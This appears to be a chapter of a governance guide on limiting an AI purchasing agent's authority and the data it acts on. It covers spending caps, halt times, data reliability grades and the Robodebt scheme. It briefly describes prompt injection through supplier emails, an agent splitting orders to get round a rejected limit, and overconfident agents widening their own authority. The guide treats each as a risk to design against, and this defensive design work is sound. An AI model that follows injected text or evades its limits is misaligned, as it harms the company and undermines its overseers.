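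The owner needs at least as much authority as she exercises through the system, and she must be able to stop it herself at any hour without asking permission. She should accept the role in writing after someone has explained what the agent can do. Naming her does not make her personally liable to suppliers, whose contracts are with the company, and it does not relieve those above her of accountability. Under the delegations of the Australian company Incitec Pivot, for example, the chief executive may delegate powers received from the board but remains accountable to the board for them. Directors face separate questions about whether they oversaw the arrangement properly.

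The example entry below, for the distributor, uses an invented name. Limits on totals and speed belong in a separate line that the finance chief sets.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Power | Approve purchase orders for stock |
| Holder | Purchasing manager, up to $50,000 an order |
| Use of software | The holder may place orders through the purchasing agent, up to $10,000 each, for goods and from suppliers already on the approved lists. The holder has no authority to place a larger order through it. |
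| Never through software | Adding or dropping a supplier; changing bank details; signing a contract longer than one year; any decision about a member of staff or an individual's credit |
| Status of the software | The purchasing agent holds no authority of its own. Any further agent that it creates counts as part of it and shares its limits. |
| Settings | Only the holder may change the agent's instructions, suppliers or working hours. Vendor defaults have no effect until the holder has approved them in writing. |
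| Notice to suppliers | Orders above $10,000 do not bind the company unless the holder has confirmed them personally. |
| Absence or departure | The deputy purchasing manager takes over after accepting in writing. Until then the agent places no orders. |
| **Accountable owner** | **Helen Marsh, purchasing manager. She answers to the finance chief for every order placed through the agent, whether or not she saw it, and may stop the agent at any time.** |

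## Setting authority limits for a system that acts at high speed

Helen Marsh's entry in the schedule limits each order placed through the purchasing agent to $10,000. It does not yet limit how many orders the agent may place or how quickly. The finance chief has to set both limits before the agent starts work.

### Why a cap on each order is not enough

To compare a person with a system, the company needs a figure that takes account of speed. Exposure before stop is the most that the company can lose between a system's first wrong action and the moment somebody halts it:

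exposure before stop = value per action × actions per hour × hours until halted

Suppose that someone at the distributor would notice a run of bad orders and stop it within four hours, or half a working day.

| Who places the orders | Largest order | Orders per hour | Hours until halted | Exposure before stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $10,000 | 2.5 | 4 | $100,000 |
| Purchasing agent | $10,000 | 250 | 4 | $10 million |

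If the distributor buys $10 million of stock a year, the agent could commit a whole year's purchases in a morning without breaking its limit.

These figures are upper bounds, since every order would have to be wrong and as large as the cap allows. A buyer who spends $10 million in about 5,000 orders averages $2,000 an order, and at that size the agent's exposure is $2 million. The company could also resell some of the unwanted stock. But a buyer seldom makes ten unrelated mistakes in a row, whereas an agent working from one wrong figure may repeat the same mistake until someone intervenes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a made-up inventory figure that causes a chain of excessive or insufficient reorders. The agent is therefore more likely than the buyer to cause a loss close to the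 maximum.

The time until the halt is usually the least certain of the three numbers. It includes noticing the problem, reaching someone who can stop the agent, and stopping it. For the Sunday order of garden hoses, just noticing the problem took nearly 30 hours. Orders placed at full speed and full value for 30 hours would total $75 million.

### Three ways back to $100,000

The finance chief might decide that the agent should expose the company to no more than the buyer did. This is a convenient starting point, although nobody ever chose the buyer's $100,000. Three different limits would achieve it:

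| Limit | Calculation |
|---|---|
| A cap of $100 per order | $100 × 250 orders an hour × 4 hours = $100,000 |
| A cumulative limit of $100,000 in any four hours | Ten orders of $10,000, then none until four hours after the first |
| A halt within 2.4 minutes | $10,000 × 250 orders an hour × 0.04 hours = $100,000 |

The $100 cap would make the agent almost useless for buying stock. The average order is $2,000, so nearly every order would go to the purchasing manager, and the agent would only prepare her paperwork. The cap would also encourage splitting orders, since a $2,000 purchase could pass as twenty orders of $100. A cap this low makes more sense for small supplies such as packing tape.

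The cumulative limit allows 50 average orders in four hours, five times what a buyer places, so it doesn't hold up orders on an ordinary day. But in busy periods, such as March, when the distributor stocks up for the gardening season, the agent may reach the limit by mid-morning. The remaining orders then wait or go to the manager, and the company may miss a supplier's discount or run out of a product.

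A cumulative limit should apply to "any four hours" rather than to fixed blocks. If the blocks ran from eight to noon and noon to four, the agent could order $100,000 of stock just before noon and another $100,000 just after. Even with the "any four hours" wording, the limit keeps the loss to $100,000 only if somebody halts the agent within four hours. Over the 30 hours after the Sunday order, the agent could have used the full allowance eight times and ordered $800,000 of stock. The schedule therefore needs a second limit over a longer period, such as a week.

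A halt within 2.4 minutes is worth having and would leave normal business untouched, but it's a poor basis for the limit because no person could reliably achieve it. The agent would have placed only ten orders by then, and someone would have to recognise from those ten that something was wrong. IMDA warns that agents' speed makes it difficult for oversight to catch unauthorised actions before they cause harm. To halt the agent that quickly, the company would need automatic monitoring, which would sometimes stop a legitimate burst of orders.

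The cumulative limit suits the distributor best. It has little downside except on unusual days, and within the four hours it does not rely on anyone noticing a problem, provided that software blocks any order that would exceed it. The finance chief should also add up the exposures of all the company's systems. If a pricing agent and a refunds agent each had a limit of $100,000 as well, total exposure would be $300,000, and one faulty product record could trigger errors in all three systems.

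### The columns a schedule needs

For a system, the finance chief has nine things to specify.

The value of an order should include everything it commits the company to pay. A one-year subscription at $900 a month costs $10,800, but it will pass a $10,000 cap if the software checks only the first invoice.

A limit on the rate of orders can catch problems that involve too little money to exceed a limit on value. If a fault made the agent repeatedly order $40 of batteries, it would place 1,000 orders in four hours. The $40,000 total would be well within the cumulative limit, but the warehouse would have 1,000 deliveries to unload. A limit of 25 orders an hour would reduce that to 100 deliveries and still let the agent work ten times as fast as a buyer.

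The cumulative total should count each order when the agent places it, because invoices may not arrive for weeks. Cancelled orders should still count, or an agent that kept ordering and cancelling would never reach the limit. A separate total for each product is also useful. The $9,400 of hoses was within the value limit, but if the distributor sells $1,500 of hoses a month, the agent bought more than six months' supply. A limit of eight weeks' usual sales would have stopped the purchase.

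Naming the permitted counterparties limits who can profit from deceiving the agent. A supplier's email might contain a prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI model do something its user did not ask for. IMDA notes that exposure to outside systems makes an agent more vulnerable to this. If the agent may buy only from approved suppliers, the attacker has to be an approved supplier or impersonate one. A weekly spending limit for each supplier limits the damage if that happens.

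Reversibility is easy to misjudge because the cancel button in software often has no effect on the supplier. IMDA points out that an agent can easily reschedule a wrongly booked meeting, but changes that create obligations, such as a contract or sale, are harder to undo. The distributor should therefore find out when each supplier stops accepting free cancellations. It might allow the agent's full $10,000 only for orders it can cancel free until noon the next working day, and $2,000 for anything else, such as goods made to order. Suppliers may withdraw free cancellation if the distributor uses it often.

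Restricting the agent's hours keeps the four-hour assumption true. If the agent works only on weekdays from eight until four, somebody is there to halt it, and staff can review the day's orders before they go home. The restriction has little downside if the suppliers don't dispatch goods at weekends. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, IMDA also advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for extended periods.

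An expiry date forces someone to review the agent's authority. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority last for a fixed time or a single session. The distributor could use six months, Carbon Revolution's maximum for temporary delegations. After the expiry date, the agent's authority should be zero until someone renews it, so the date should not be in the middle of the gardening season.

Sub-delegation could multiply every other limit. If the agent created five more agents and each had its own $100,000 allowance, the six together could commit $600,000 in four hours. Helen Marsh's entry prevents this by making any further agents share the first one's limits. IMDA similarly recommends that an agent's authority generally be non-transferable.

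Finally, the company needs a rule against splitting one purchase into several, and the rule must define "one purchase" so that software can apply it. The distributor could treat orders as one purchase if they are placed within three days, for the same or similar goods, with the same supplier or suppliers under common ownership. If the agent ordered $40,000 of shelving in five lots of $8,000, the second lot would bring the combined order to $16,000, and the order would go to the manager.

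An agent might split an order without intending to evade a limit. If the software rejects a $40,000 order and the agent still has to fill the shelves, trying smaller orders is an obvious next step. The definition will also catch innocent cases, such as a second order placed because the first sold out in a day. A shorter period would catch fewer of these but be easier to get around. The weekly total for each supplier helps catch orders spread over more than three days.

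### Sorting decisions before setting the numbers

The columns are the same for every system, but the numbers should depend on the decision. For some decisions, the right limit is zero.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is guidance covering four areas: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The minister launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published a revised version on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

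IMDA separates how bad a failure would be from how likely it is. Severity depends on factors such as how much error the business can tolerate, what sensitive data the agent can see, and whether its actions are reversible. Likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, and the agent's exposure to outside systems. An agent from an outside vendor adds to the risk if the company cannot see how it works.

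IMDA also distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it decides what to do. The distributor could limit the agent's actions by letting it place orders but not change them, and limit its freedom to decide by giving it a fixed procedure for comparing quotations. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between authority and autonomy in supply chains. It tests a measure of autonomy in a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which businesses at successive stages of a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs, and more autonomy helped the businesses nearer the producer but harmed those nearer the customer. A simulated game is limited evidence about a real warehouse, but the result is a reason not to assume that giving an agent more autonomy will reduce costs.

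The framework's most practical example is Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an AI agent. The change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before the agent started work, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

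| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Act when the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, diagnosis of failed connections | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
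| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The scheme is simple enough for a small company to copy. At the distributor, reorders of regular stock would go in the first tier, goods made to order in the second, and new suppliers and bank details in the third. Managers are most likely to overlook the question about human review. At full speed the agent places an order every 14 seconds, so a rule that a person must check each one would not be followed in practice. If nobody can realistically review a serious decision, the agent should not be allowed to make it.

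Some of Dayos's choices are less convincing. It counts access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing access does not make a person forget what they have already read. The line between an access request in the first tier and a change to permissions in the third is also unclear. The user who asks for the agent's action is also the one who confirms it, so the confirmation does not protect against a dishonest user. The case study gives no error rates, so it shows that the scheme was workable for Dayos but not how well it prevented mistakes.

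*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) also considers how clearly the data determines the answer. Its AI Decision Matrix compares this ambiguity with risk, meaning the consequences of a wrong decision. The researchers, who work with the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, drew on 30 interviews with executives at nine global companies. Their main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than 50 AI agents in operation in early 2026.

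| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, with a person watching for patterns. One New Zealand's agents select customers for marketing campaigns. | Consequential: automate within set limits, with people handling exceptions. Agents upgrade customers' plans. |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let people and AI experiment together. Agents suggest ideas for campaigns. | Strategic: people lead and AI supports them. An agent recommends how to manage the network's power use. |

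One New Zealand's leaders began with the constraint that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. They use it to decide which customer interactions to automate and which need a person. The company tries each agent on a small group of customers first and deploys none without a named business owner. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles financial records, while a finance specialist in the data team built and maintained it.

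Ambiguity helps to explain what went wrong with the hoses. Restocking items that have run low is fairly unambiguous, because the sales records largely determine the answer. Judging future demand from a promotional email is much more ambiguous, although the resulting purchase order looks the same. The finance chief could therefore let the agent restock regular items but require it to refer to Helen Marsh any purchase based on a prediction of new demand.

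But the matrix does not include speed. Sebastian and colleagues define risk by the consequences of getting a decision wrong, and by that standard a $2,000 order is routine, but a thousand of them in four hours are not. The distributor should use exposure before stop as its measure of risk when placing a decision in the matrix. The evidence is also thin, since it consists mainly of executives describing their own companies, and One New Zealand approved some of the material. The briefing does not report how often One New Zealand's agents got a price wrong.

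### Making the limit depend on confidence

Fixed limits treat a $4,000 order that is clearly right the same as one that is little better than a guess. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action is in the envelope if the agent has understood the task correctly, relied on permitted evidence, followed the permitted procedure, and acted within its authority. In the paper's example, an agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. Otherwise, it must ask.

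Since nobody can always be certain that an action meets the conditions, they also give a version that uses probability. The agent may act if

probability that all four conditions hold ≥ threshold for an action of that severity

and the threshold never falls as severity rises. They don't say what the threshold should be. One way to set it is to compare the cost of asking a person with the expected loss from not asking. The two are equal when

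threshold = 1 − (cost of asking ÷ loss if the action is wrong)

Suppose that referring an order to Helen Marsh costs the distributor $40 in time and delay, that she would catch any mistake, and that a wrong order loses 20% of its value. A wrong $4,000 order then loses $800, so the system should refer the order unless it is at least 95% likely to be right. A wrong $8,000 order loses $1,600, which raises the threshold to 97.5%.

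The agent is about to order $4,000 of paint. Software can check exactly whether the order is within Marsh's limits and whether the agent has compared two quotations, as the procedure requires. The other two conditions are matters of judgement. The estimated probability is 97% that the warehouse needs the paint and 99% that the price list is current. The probability that both are true must be between 96% and 97%, however the two are related. This is above the 95% threshold, so the agent may place the order. For an $8,000 order, the threshold would be 97.5%, and the agent would have to ask.

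The proposal relies on an estimated probability, which may be wrong. If the agent makes the estimate, an overconfident agent will in effect extend its own authority. A supplier could also word its emails to raise the agent's confidence. Armesto and Kolb accept that such estimates can be miscalibrated or gamed, and they report no empirical test of their proposal.

The company can check the agent's estimates against what happened. If the estimates are accurate, about 4% of the orders it rated 96% likely to be right should be wrong. This check is weakest where the threshold is highest, because large orders are rare. If the distributor placed 50 orders of about $8,000 in a year and all of them were right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The distributor would need about 120 correct orders in a row to show that the rate was below 2.5%. That would take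 more than two years, and the software vendor would probably have changed the model by then.

A high probability that each order is right also gives little assurance that all of them are. If each of 25 orders had a 96.5% chance of being right and the errors were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one was wrong. Similarly, Armesto and Kolb note that steps which are each permissible may be forbidden in combination, as when one person both drafts a payment instruction and approves the payment. The envelope therefore also needs conditions on the whole sequence of actions, including its cumulative risk.

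These are good reasons for the distributor to let a confidence estimate reduce the agent's authority but never increase it. The agent should refer a doubtful order to Marsh even if the order is within every limit, and it should not be able to exceed a limit even if its confidence estimate is 99.9%.

### Checking who really decides

These limits start from the company's existing authority schedule, which may not match how decisions are made in practice. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that people have long compensated for the difference between written and actual authority, and that an AI agent cannot perceive that difference. Shariff expects that most companies now deploying agents have either never written down who holds authority over important decisions or never compared the document with practice.

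Shariff's main example is an invented consumer goods company where a regional director must approve any discount above 10%. The director is new, and sales staff still take difficult cases to her predecessor, who no longer has authority over prices. Sales and finance calculate the percentage differently, so they disagree about which discounts need approval. Staff often agree urgent deals by telephone and enter them in the system later. The system may still list the predecessor as the approver. An agent set up from those records would follow them faithfully, but its decisions would bear little relation to how the company actually sets discounts.

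Shariff suggests three ways to find such differences. A company can compare the recorded approver of past decisions with the emails and notes that show who decided. It can analyse who communicates with whom, although this raises privacy problems and in some countries requires consulting employees' representatives. It can also interview staff about whom they would consult. Before anyone uses the findings to set up an agent, someone from the business should confirm that the written policy is current, an engineer that the records are complete, and someone from compliance, audit or risk that the proposed use is proportionate.

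Shariff, an independent researcher, has not yet tested these methods, and his proposal to combine the results into a single score seems premature. But comparing records with emails is quick and sensible even without the score. The distributor could take 60 orders from the past year that needed Helen Marsh's approval and spend ten minutes on each, or ten hours in all. Suppose that in 20 cases the warehouse supervisor had already settled the quantity, because only he knew how much space there was, and Marsh approved it within a minute. An agent built from the schedule, which doesn't mention the supervisor, would never consult him, and the distributor would first notice the problem when a lorry arrived and there was no space to unload it.

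Someone has to judge each difference between the schedule and actual practice on its merits, rather than simply copy the practice into the software. The supervisor's role is valuable, so the new schedule should include it. But if the emails had shown a buyer approving his own orders with Marsh's password, the schedule would be right and the practice would need to change.

Shariff also warns that whoever sets an agent's goals and limits gains power that existing controls may not cover, and that this person should not be the one who benefits most from a lack of scrutiny. Marsh would benefit from a generous limit because it would mean fewer interruptions, so the finance chief sets the limits instead.

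### The purchasing agent's row

The distributor spends about $200,000 on stock in an ordinary week. The finance chief sets the weekly limit at $250,000, which leaves some room for busy weeks and equals the largest single order the finance chief may approve. The completed row adds these limits to Helen Marsh's existing entry, and that entry's prohibitions on the agent still apply.

| Column | Purchasing agent |
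|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Helen Marsh, purchasing manager |
| Decisions covered | Restocking items that the company already sells regularly; purchases based on a prediction of new demand go to the owner |
| Value | $10,000 per order, including delivery, tax and all later payments |
| Rate | 25 orders an hour |
| Cumulative total | $100,000 in any four hours and $250,000 in any seven days, counting cancelled orders; no more than eight weeks' usual sales of any item |
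| Counterparties | Approved suppliers only; $50,000 per supplier in any seven days |
| Reversibility | Full value only if the company can cancel free of charge until noon the next working day; otherwise $2,000 per order |
| Hours | Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027; the agent places no orders after that unless the finance chief renews its authority |
| Sub-delegation | None; any further agent shares these limits |
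| Splitting | Orders for the same or similar goods within three days count as one order if they go to the same supplier or to suppliers under common ownership |
| Doubtful orders | The agent refers them to the owner, even within the limits; no level of confidence allows it to exceed a limit |
| Warehouse space | The warehouse supervisor confirms any order of more than ten pallets |
| Changes to this row | The owner may tighten any limit; only the finance chief may relax one |
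| Exposure before stop | $100,000 if someone halts the agent within four hours; $250,000 if nobody notices for a week |

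## Deciding which data a system may act on

Most of the limits in the purchasing agent's row of the schedule depend on accurate records. The agent may buy only from approved suppliers, so anyone who can add a name to the supplier list can extend the agent's authority. It may buy no more than eight weeks' usual sales of an item, so one extra zero in the sales figures makes that limit ten times as large. The schedule caps the company's losses when the agent acts on bad data, and the data governance policy has to make such actions rare.

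The distributor's current policy mainly covers who may see each class of data. That is nearly enough for people, who decide for themselves how to respond to what they read. A buyer who opened the promotional email about garden hoses might have checked last year's sales, called another supplier or deleted the email, but the agent ordered $9,400 of hoses. Both had permission to read the email, so no access rule could have prevented the order. For a system that acts, the policy must also state which actions each kind of data may trigger.

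### Grading data by how far to believe it

Companies usually classify data by secrecy, with labels such as public, internal and confidential. These labels indicate how much harm a leak would do, but not how much harm would result if someone believed the data and it was false. An anonymous complaint about a supplier, for instance, may be highly confidential and untrue.

Reliability depends largely on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have altered it. The distributor could manage with four grades:

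| Grade | Example | Who could have altered it | What it may cause without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | Signed supplier contract | Only the finance chief's staff | An order on the contract's terms |
| Company record | Stock count | Warehouse staff | A reorder of a regular item |
| Outside claim | Supplier's email or web page | Anyone outside the company | A question to the supplier, or a message to the purchasing manager |
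| Inference | The agent's own estimate or summary | The agent, and whoever wrote what it read | A request for someone to check |

The data owner and the system's accountable owner should agree on each entry in the last column, and either should be able to refuse. A data owner such as the head of sales knows how reliable the customer order history is, but probably not what the purchasing agent does with it.

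A conclusion should take the lowest grade of anything it depends on. Designers of secure computer systems have used versions of this rule since the 1970s. Suppose the contract price of compost is $5 a bag and a supplier's email offers it at $3.80. The $1.20 saving is calculated from the emailed price, which is an outside claim, so the saving is an outside claim too. The agent may tell Helen Marsh about it but not act on it.

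Strictly applied, this rule would stop much useful work, because quotations arrive by email. The policy therefore needs a way to raise a grade. A clerk could confirm the quotation by telephone, or software could match it against the signed contract. The agent must not be able to raise the grade on its own judgment that an email seems genuine. If a clerk had to confirm 300 of the distributor's 5,000 orders a year, at five minutes each, the work would take 25 hours.

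The grade also has to stay with the data when software copies it. In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI. Its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* describes "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent makes up a plausible fact and passes it on through databases or to other agents. At the distributor, the purchasing agent might estimate that 12 cases of paint are left and write the number into the stock table. Unless the number carries its grade, a pricing agent would read it as a warehouse count, and nobody looking at the table could tell it was a guess.

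### Treating outside text as information, never as instruction

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A buyer reading a supplier's letter knows that it isn't from her manager, but an AI agent may follow an instruction in the letter as though her manager had written it. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, which makes it rarer but does not rule it out.

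Somebody has to decide which text counts as an instruction to the agent. Companies tend to leave the problem to their security staff, but this is a question about data, and the policy can answer it in two lines. The agent's instructions come from its row in the schedule and from the settings Marsh has approved. Everything else it reads is information, however official or urgent it looks.

A text's label should depend on who wrote it, not on where the company stores it. A product description in the distributor's own catalogue may be the supplier's wording, and a delivery note in the order system may be the customer's. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) is a law firm's summary of a call for evidence that the ICO opened in October. It reports the regulator's concern that malicious instructions could spread across connected systems if an agent retrieves outside information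 and updates an internal database on its own. If the purchasing agent copied a supplier's text into the catalogue without a label, every other agent that used the catalogue would read it as the company's own.

One precaution is to reduce outside text to fixed fields before it reaches the agent that places orders. Separate software reads a quotation and passes on only the product code, price, quantity and delivery date. Someone can still put a false price in the price field, but the field has no room for a sentence telling the agent to ignore its limits. Useful remarks also get lost, such as a warning that the new hoses need a different fitting, but the distributor could send those to a buyer.

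With this rule, nobody has to work out whether a message is malicious. The promotional email about hoses was honest advertising, but it cost the distributor as much as a modest fraud would have. Under the rule, it could only have led to a message to Marsh.

Some outside messages, such as a manufacturer's safety recall, ought to take effect at once. The distributor could let outside text make the agent more cautious but never less. A recall notice for a paint would then pause orders for that paint and alert Marsh. A competitor might send a false recall, but pausing paint orders for a morning costs very little. Acting on a false notice of new bank details could cost the distributor the whole payment.

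### Restricting combinations

Pieces of data that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. Suppose the distributor replaces its credit model with an agent that reads a shopkeeper's orders, delivery instructions and emails. These show that she has switched to smaller boxes, asked the driver to carry them in, and moved her deliveries away from Tuesday mornings. Someone who noticed all three changes might guess that she is having medical treatment, and the agent might cut her credit on that basis, even though no document mentions her health.

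Health data is one of the "special categories" that need extra legal justification. The ICO warns that an agentic system may infer and use such data even when its stated purpose doesn't involve any, and expects companies to assess whether this could happen. If it could, the company needs a lawful basis and a specific legal condition for using the data, and must make sure people know. Alternatively, it can restrict the system's ability to make the inference. Relying on explicit consent may be difficult because people need a genuine choice, which a shopkeeper doesn't have if she must agree or lose her credit.

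The policy should list the combinations of data that each system may use and forbid the rest, because a list of forbidden combinations would never be complete. The four classes in the distributor's original policy can combine in 11 ways, and twenty classes can combine in more than a million. Restocking needs stock counts, price lists, the supplier list and weekly sales totals for each product. It does not need customers' names, so the company can give the agent those totals instead of the order history without making restocking worse.

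Agents that can exchange messages should count as one system under this rule. Separating staff records from delivery records achieves little if the agent holding one can request data from the agent holding the other. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO has also asked companies about session isolation, which keeps data from one user's session out of another's.

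### Stating a purpose when nobody knows the next step

The purpose for which a payroll program uses data is easy to state, because the program's author knows every step, but an agent's purpose is much harder to state. The National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) questions how a company can keep to its stated purposes when it may have no real control over what the agent collects and uses.

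Many companies will be tempted to write something like "to support the efficient running of the business", which covers everything and therefore limits nothing. The ICO lists purposes drawn too broadly, to allow for open-ended tasks, among the new risks of agentic AI. Listing every permitted step would be precise, but would turn the agent into a fixed rule. A workable purpose fixes the result, the data and the effect, and leaves the steps open:

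"To keep regularly stocked items available at agreed prices, using stock, sales-total and supplier data, by placing orders within the schedule."

The distributor can test the wording by asking two managers to sort ten imagined uses into allowed and not allowed. The wording clearly allows comparing suppliers' delivery times, but not using the time of suppliers' emails to guess which are short of cash. If the managers disagree about more than one or two uses, the wording is too vague.

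The ICO points out that each stage also needs its own purpose. Testing the agent on last year's orders, running it and improving it are separate activities, and a good reason for one does not cover the others. Vendors often want to use customers' records to improve their products. Legal 500 reports the ICO's view that calling such work "research" doesn't bring it within the rules that let scientific researchers reuse personal data, and that purely internal commercial development is unlikely to qualify. The firm adds that the ICO's guidance of February 2026 seemed more permissive about training AI. Because the position is unsettled, the distributor should specify in the contract whether the vendor may use its records this way.

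An agent will eventually find a use for data that nobody planned. According to Legal 500, the ICO is clear that an agent's ability to find a new use does not make it compatible with the original purpose. A person has to decide whether the use is compatible, and the GDPR lists what to consider: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, its sensitivity, the consequences for people, and any safeguards.

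Suppose the agent notices that shops which later close tend to stop ordering seed in January, and proposes to predict closures from the order history. The distributor could use the prediction to forecast total demand for seed. This use is close to the original purpose, needs only totals, and leaves no shopkeeper worse off. The distributor could also use the prediction to cut an individual shopkeeper's credit. She gave the company her orders so that it could deliver seed, and she might lose her business because of a guess. The head of sales should allow the forecast and refuse the credit cut, although both use the same data.

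Organisations have little established practice to copy. Rijo counted 30 requests for evidence in the ICO's call, of which eight concern transparency and only three concern fairness and purpose limitation. One of those three is for real examples of compatibility assessments, which suggests that the ICO has not seen many.

### Memory and deletion

Many agents save notes from one task for use in later ones. The distributor's policy is to delete customer order history after five years, but an agent's note that "the shop in Mill Lane always pays late" could outlast the invoices needed to check it.

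The ICO reports a concern that wrong information in an agent's memory, whether the agent read it or made it up, will affect many decisions. Suppose the purchasing agent has noted that one paint supplier offers a discount that has since ended. It keeps buying $4,000 of paint a week there, though another supplier would charge 5% less. The company loses $200 a week, or $5,200 in six months. Every order is within the limits and the warehouse needs the paint, so nothing else in the schedule would catch the mistake. If notes expired after 30 days, the agent would have to look up the price again after at most five such orders, which would limit the loss to $1,000.

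The policy could contain these rules:

- Every note records its source, date and purpose, and never has a higher grade than its source.
- A note expires after 30 days, or when the company must delete the source, if that is sooner.
- When someone corrects or deletes a record, software deletes every note based on it.
- The agent keeps no notes about identifiable people beyond the names and work addresses of suppliers' contacts.
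- Nobody trains a model on personal data that the company may later have to delete.

The last rule exists because deleting a note takes a second, while removing something from a trained model is difficult and may require retraining. The ICO also warns that outsiders may be able to extract personal information embedded in a model. People can ask a company to correct or erase what it holds about them, and the company cannot comply unless it can find every copy.

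An agent that forgets everything after a month will repeat old mistakes and ask suppliers questions they have already answered. The company can avoid this by moving lasting knowledge into its own records. If the agent learns that a supplier closes for two weeks in August, a clerk can confirm it and add it to the supplier record, where someone is responsible for it and other staff can see it. The log of what the agent did is separate from its memory, and the company will usually need to keep the log much longer.

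### Blocking the order when the data is too old

Most data policies rely on staff to notice when data falls short of the company's standard. For the agent, the company has to turn that standard into a condition that software checks before each order. Mondaq's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI*, which gives legal advice on the January report, similarly recommends verifying information at critical decision points.

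| Data | The order may proceed only if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier record | A person confirmed it in the last 90 days | Block the order and ask a purchasing clerk to confirm the record |
| Price | It comes from the current price list or an unexpired quotation | Block the order and ask the supplier for a price |
| Stock count | The warehouse counted the item in the last 30 days and the figure is not negative | Block the order and ask for a count |
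| Sales totals | They run up to yesterday and include the same weeks last year | Send the order to the purchasing manager |

A missing date counts as too old, and the agent cannot change any of the dates. The 90 days should run from the date a person last confirmed the supplier record, not the date somebody last edited it. If a clerk corrects a misspelt street name, most databases will show the record as updated today, even if nobody has checked the payment terms since 2023.

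The right maximum age depends on how quickly records become wrong. If 2% of correct supplier records became wrong each month, about 6% would be wrong after three months without a check and about 21% after a year. The distributor can replace the assumed 2% with its own figure by counting how many records needed changes when clerks last checked them.

At ten minutes per check, confirming all 200 suppliers every 90 days would take about 135 staff hours a year. If 40 suppliers received most of the money, the distributor could check those every 90 days and the others once a year, which would take about 54 hours. The schedule could allow only smaller orders from suppliers with older records.

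A rule that blocks orders will sometimes block good ones. If the clerks confirmed every record in the first week of December, the records would all expire in early March, as the gardening season begins. Staggering the checks and sending a reminder two weeks before each expiry would prevent most of these mistaken blocks. Clerks in a hurry may also press "confirm" without checking anything, so the form should include a field for what they compared the record with.

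### Robodebt

Data can be recent and accurate but still unsuitable for the decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme used unsuitable data nationwide, in a calculation that required only division.

The government started the robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, going back to the financial year 2010–11. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly figures. The Department of Human Services divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what each person had reported. Where they differed, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Officers had previously checked such differences by hand and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme removed that step and left recipients to prove the figure wrong, sometimes for jobs they had left years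 before.

A simplified case shows the error. Someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| Each fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefit (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
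| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | No benefit to cut | $0 |
| Cut based on averaging | No benefit to cut | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 |

The false debt is 13 × $425 = $5,525. This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The tax office's figure of $26,000 is also correct, so an audit of the tax data would have found no fault. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, so a test on people in steady jobs would have found no problem either. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that many recipients' earnings varied during the year, particularly those of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

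The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that averaging as used in the scheme did not produce accurate results. Raising debts this way also contravened the Social Security Act. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, but Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at $1.73 billion against more than 400,000 people, an average of up to about $4,300 each.

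Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government nevertheless continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. A sound data policy could have stopped the method at the start by stating that a yearly income figure can justify asking someone for payslips but not raising a debt.

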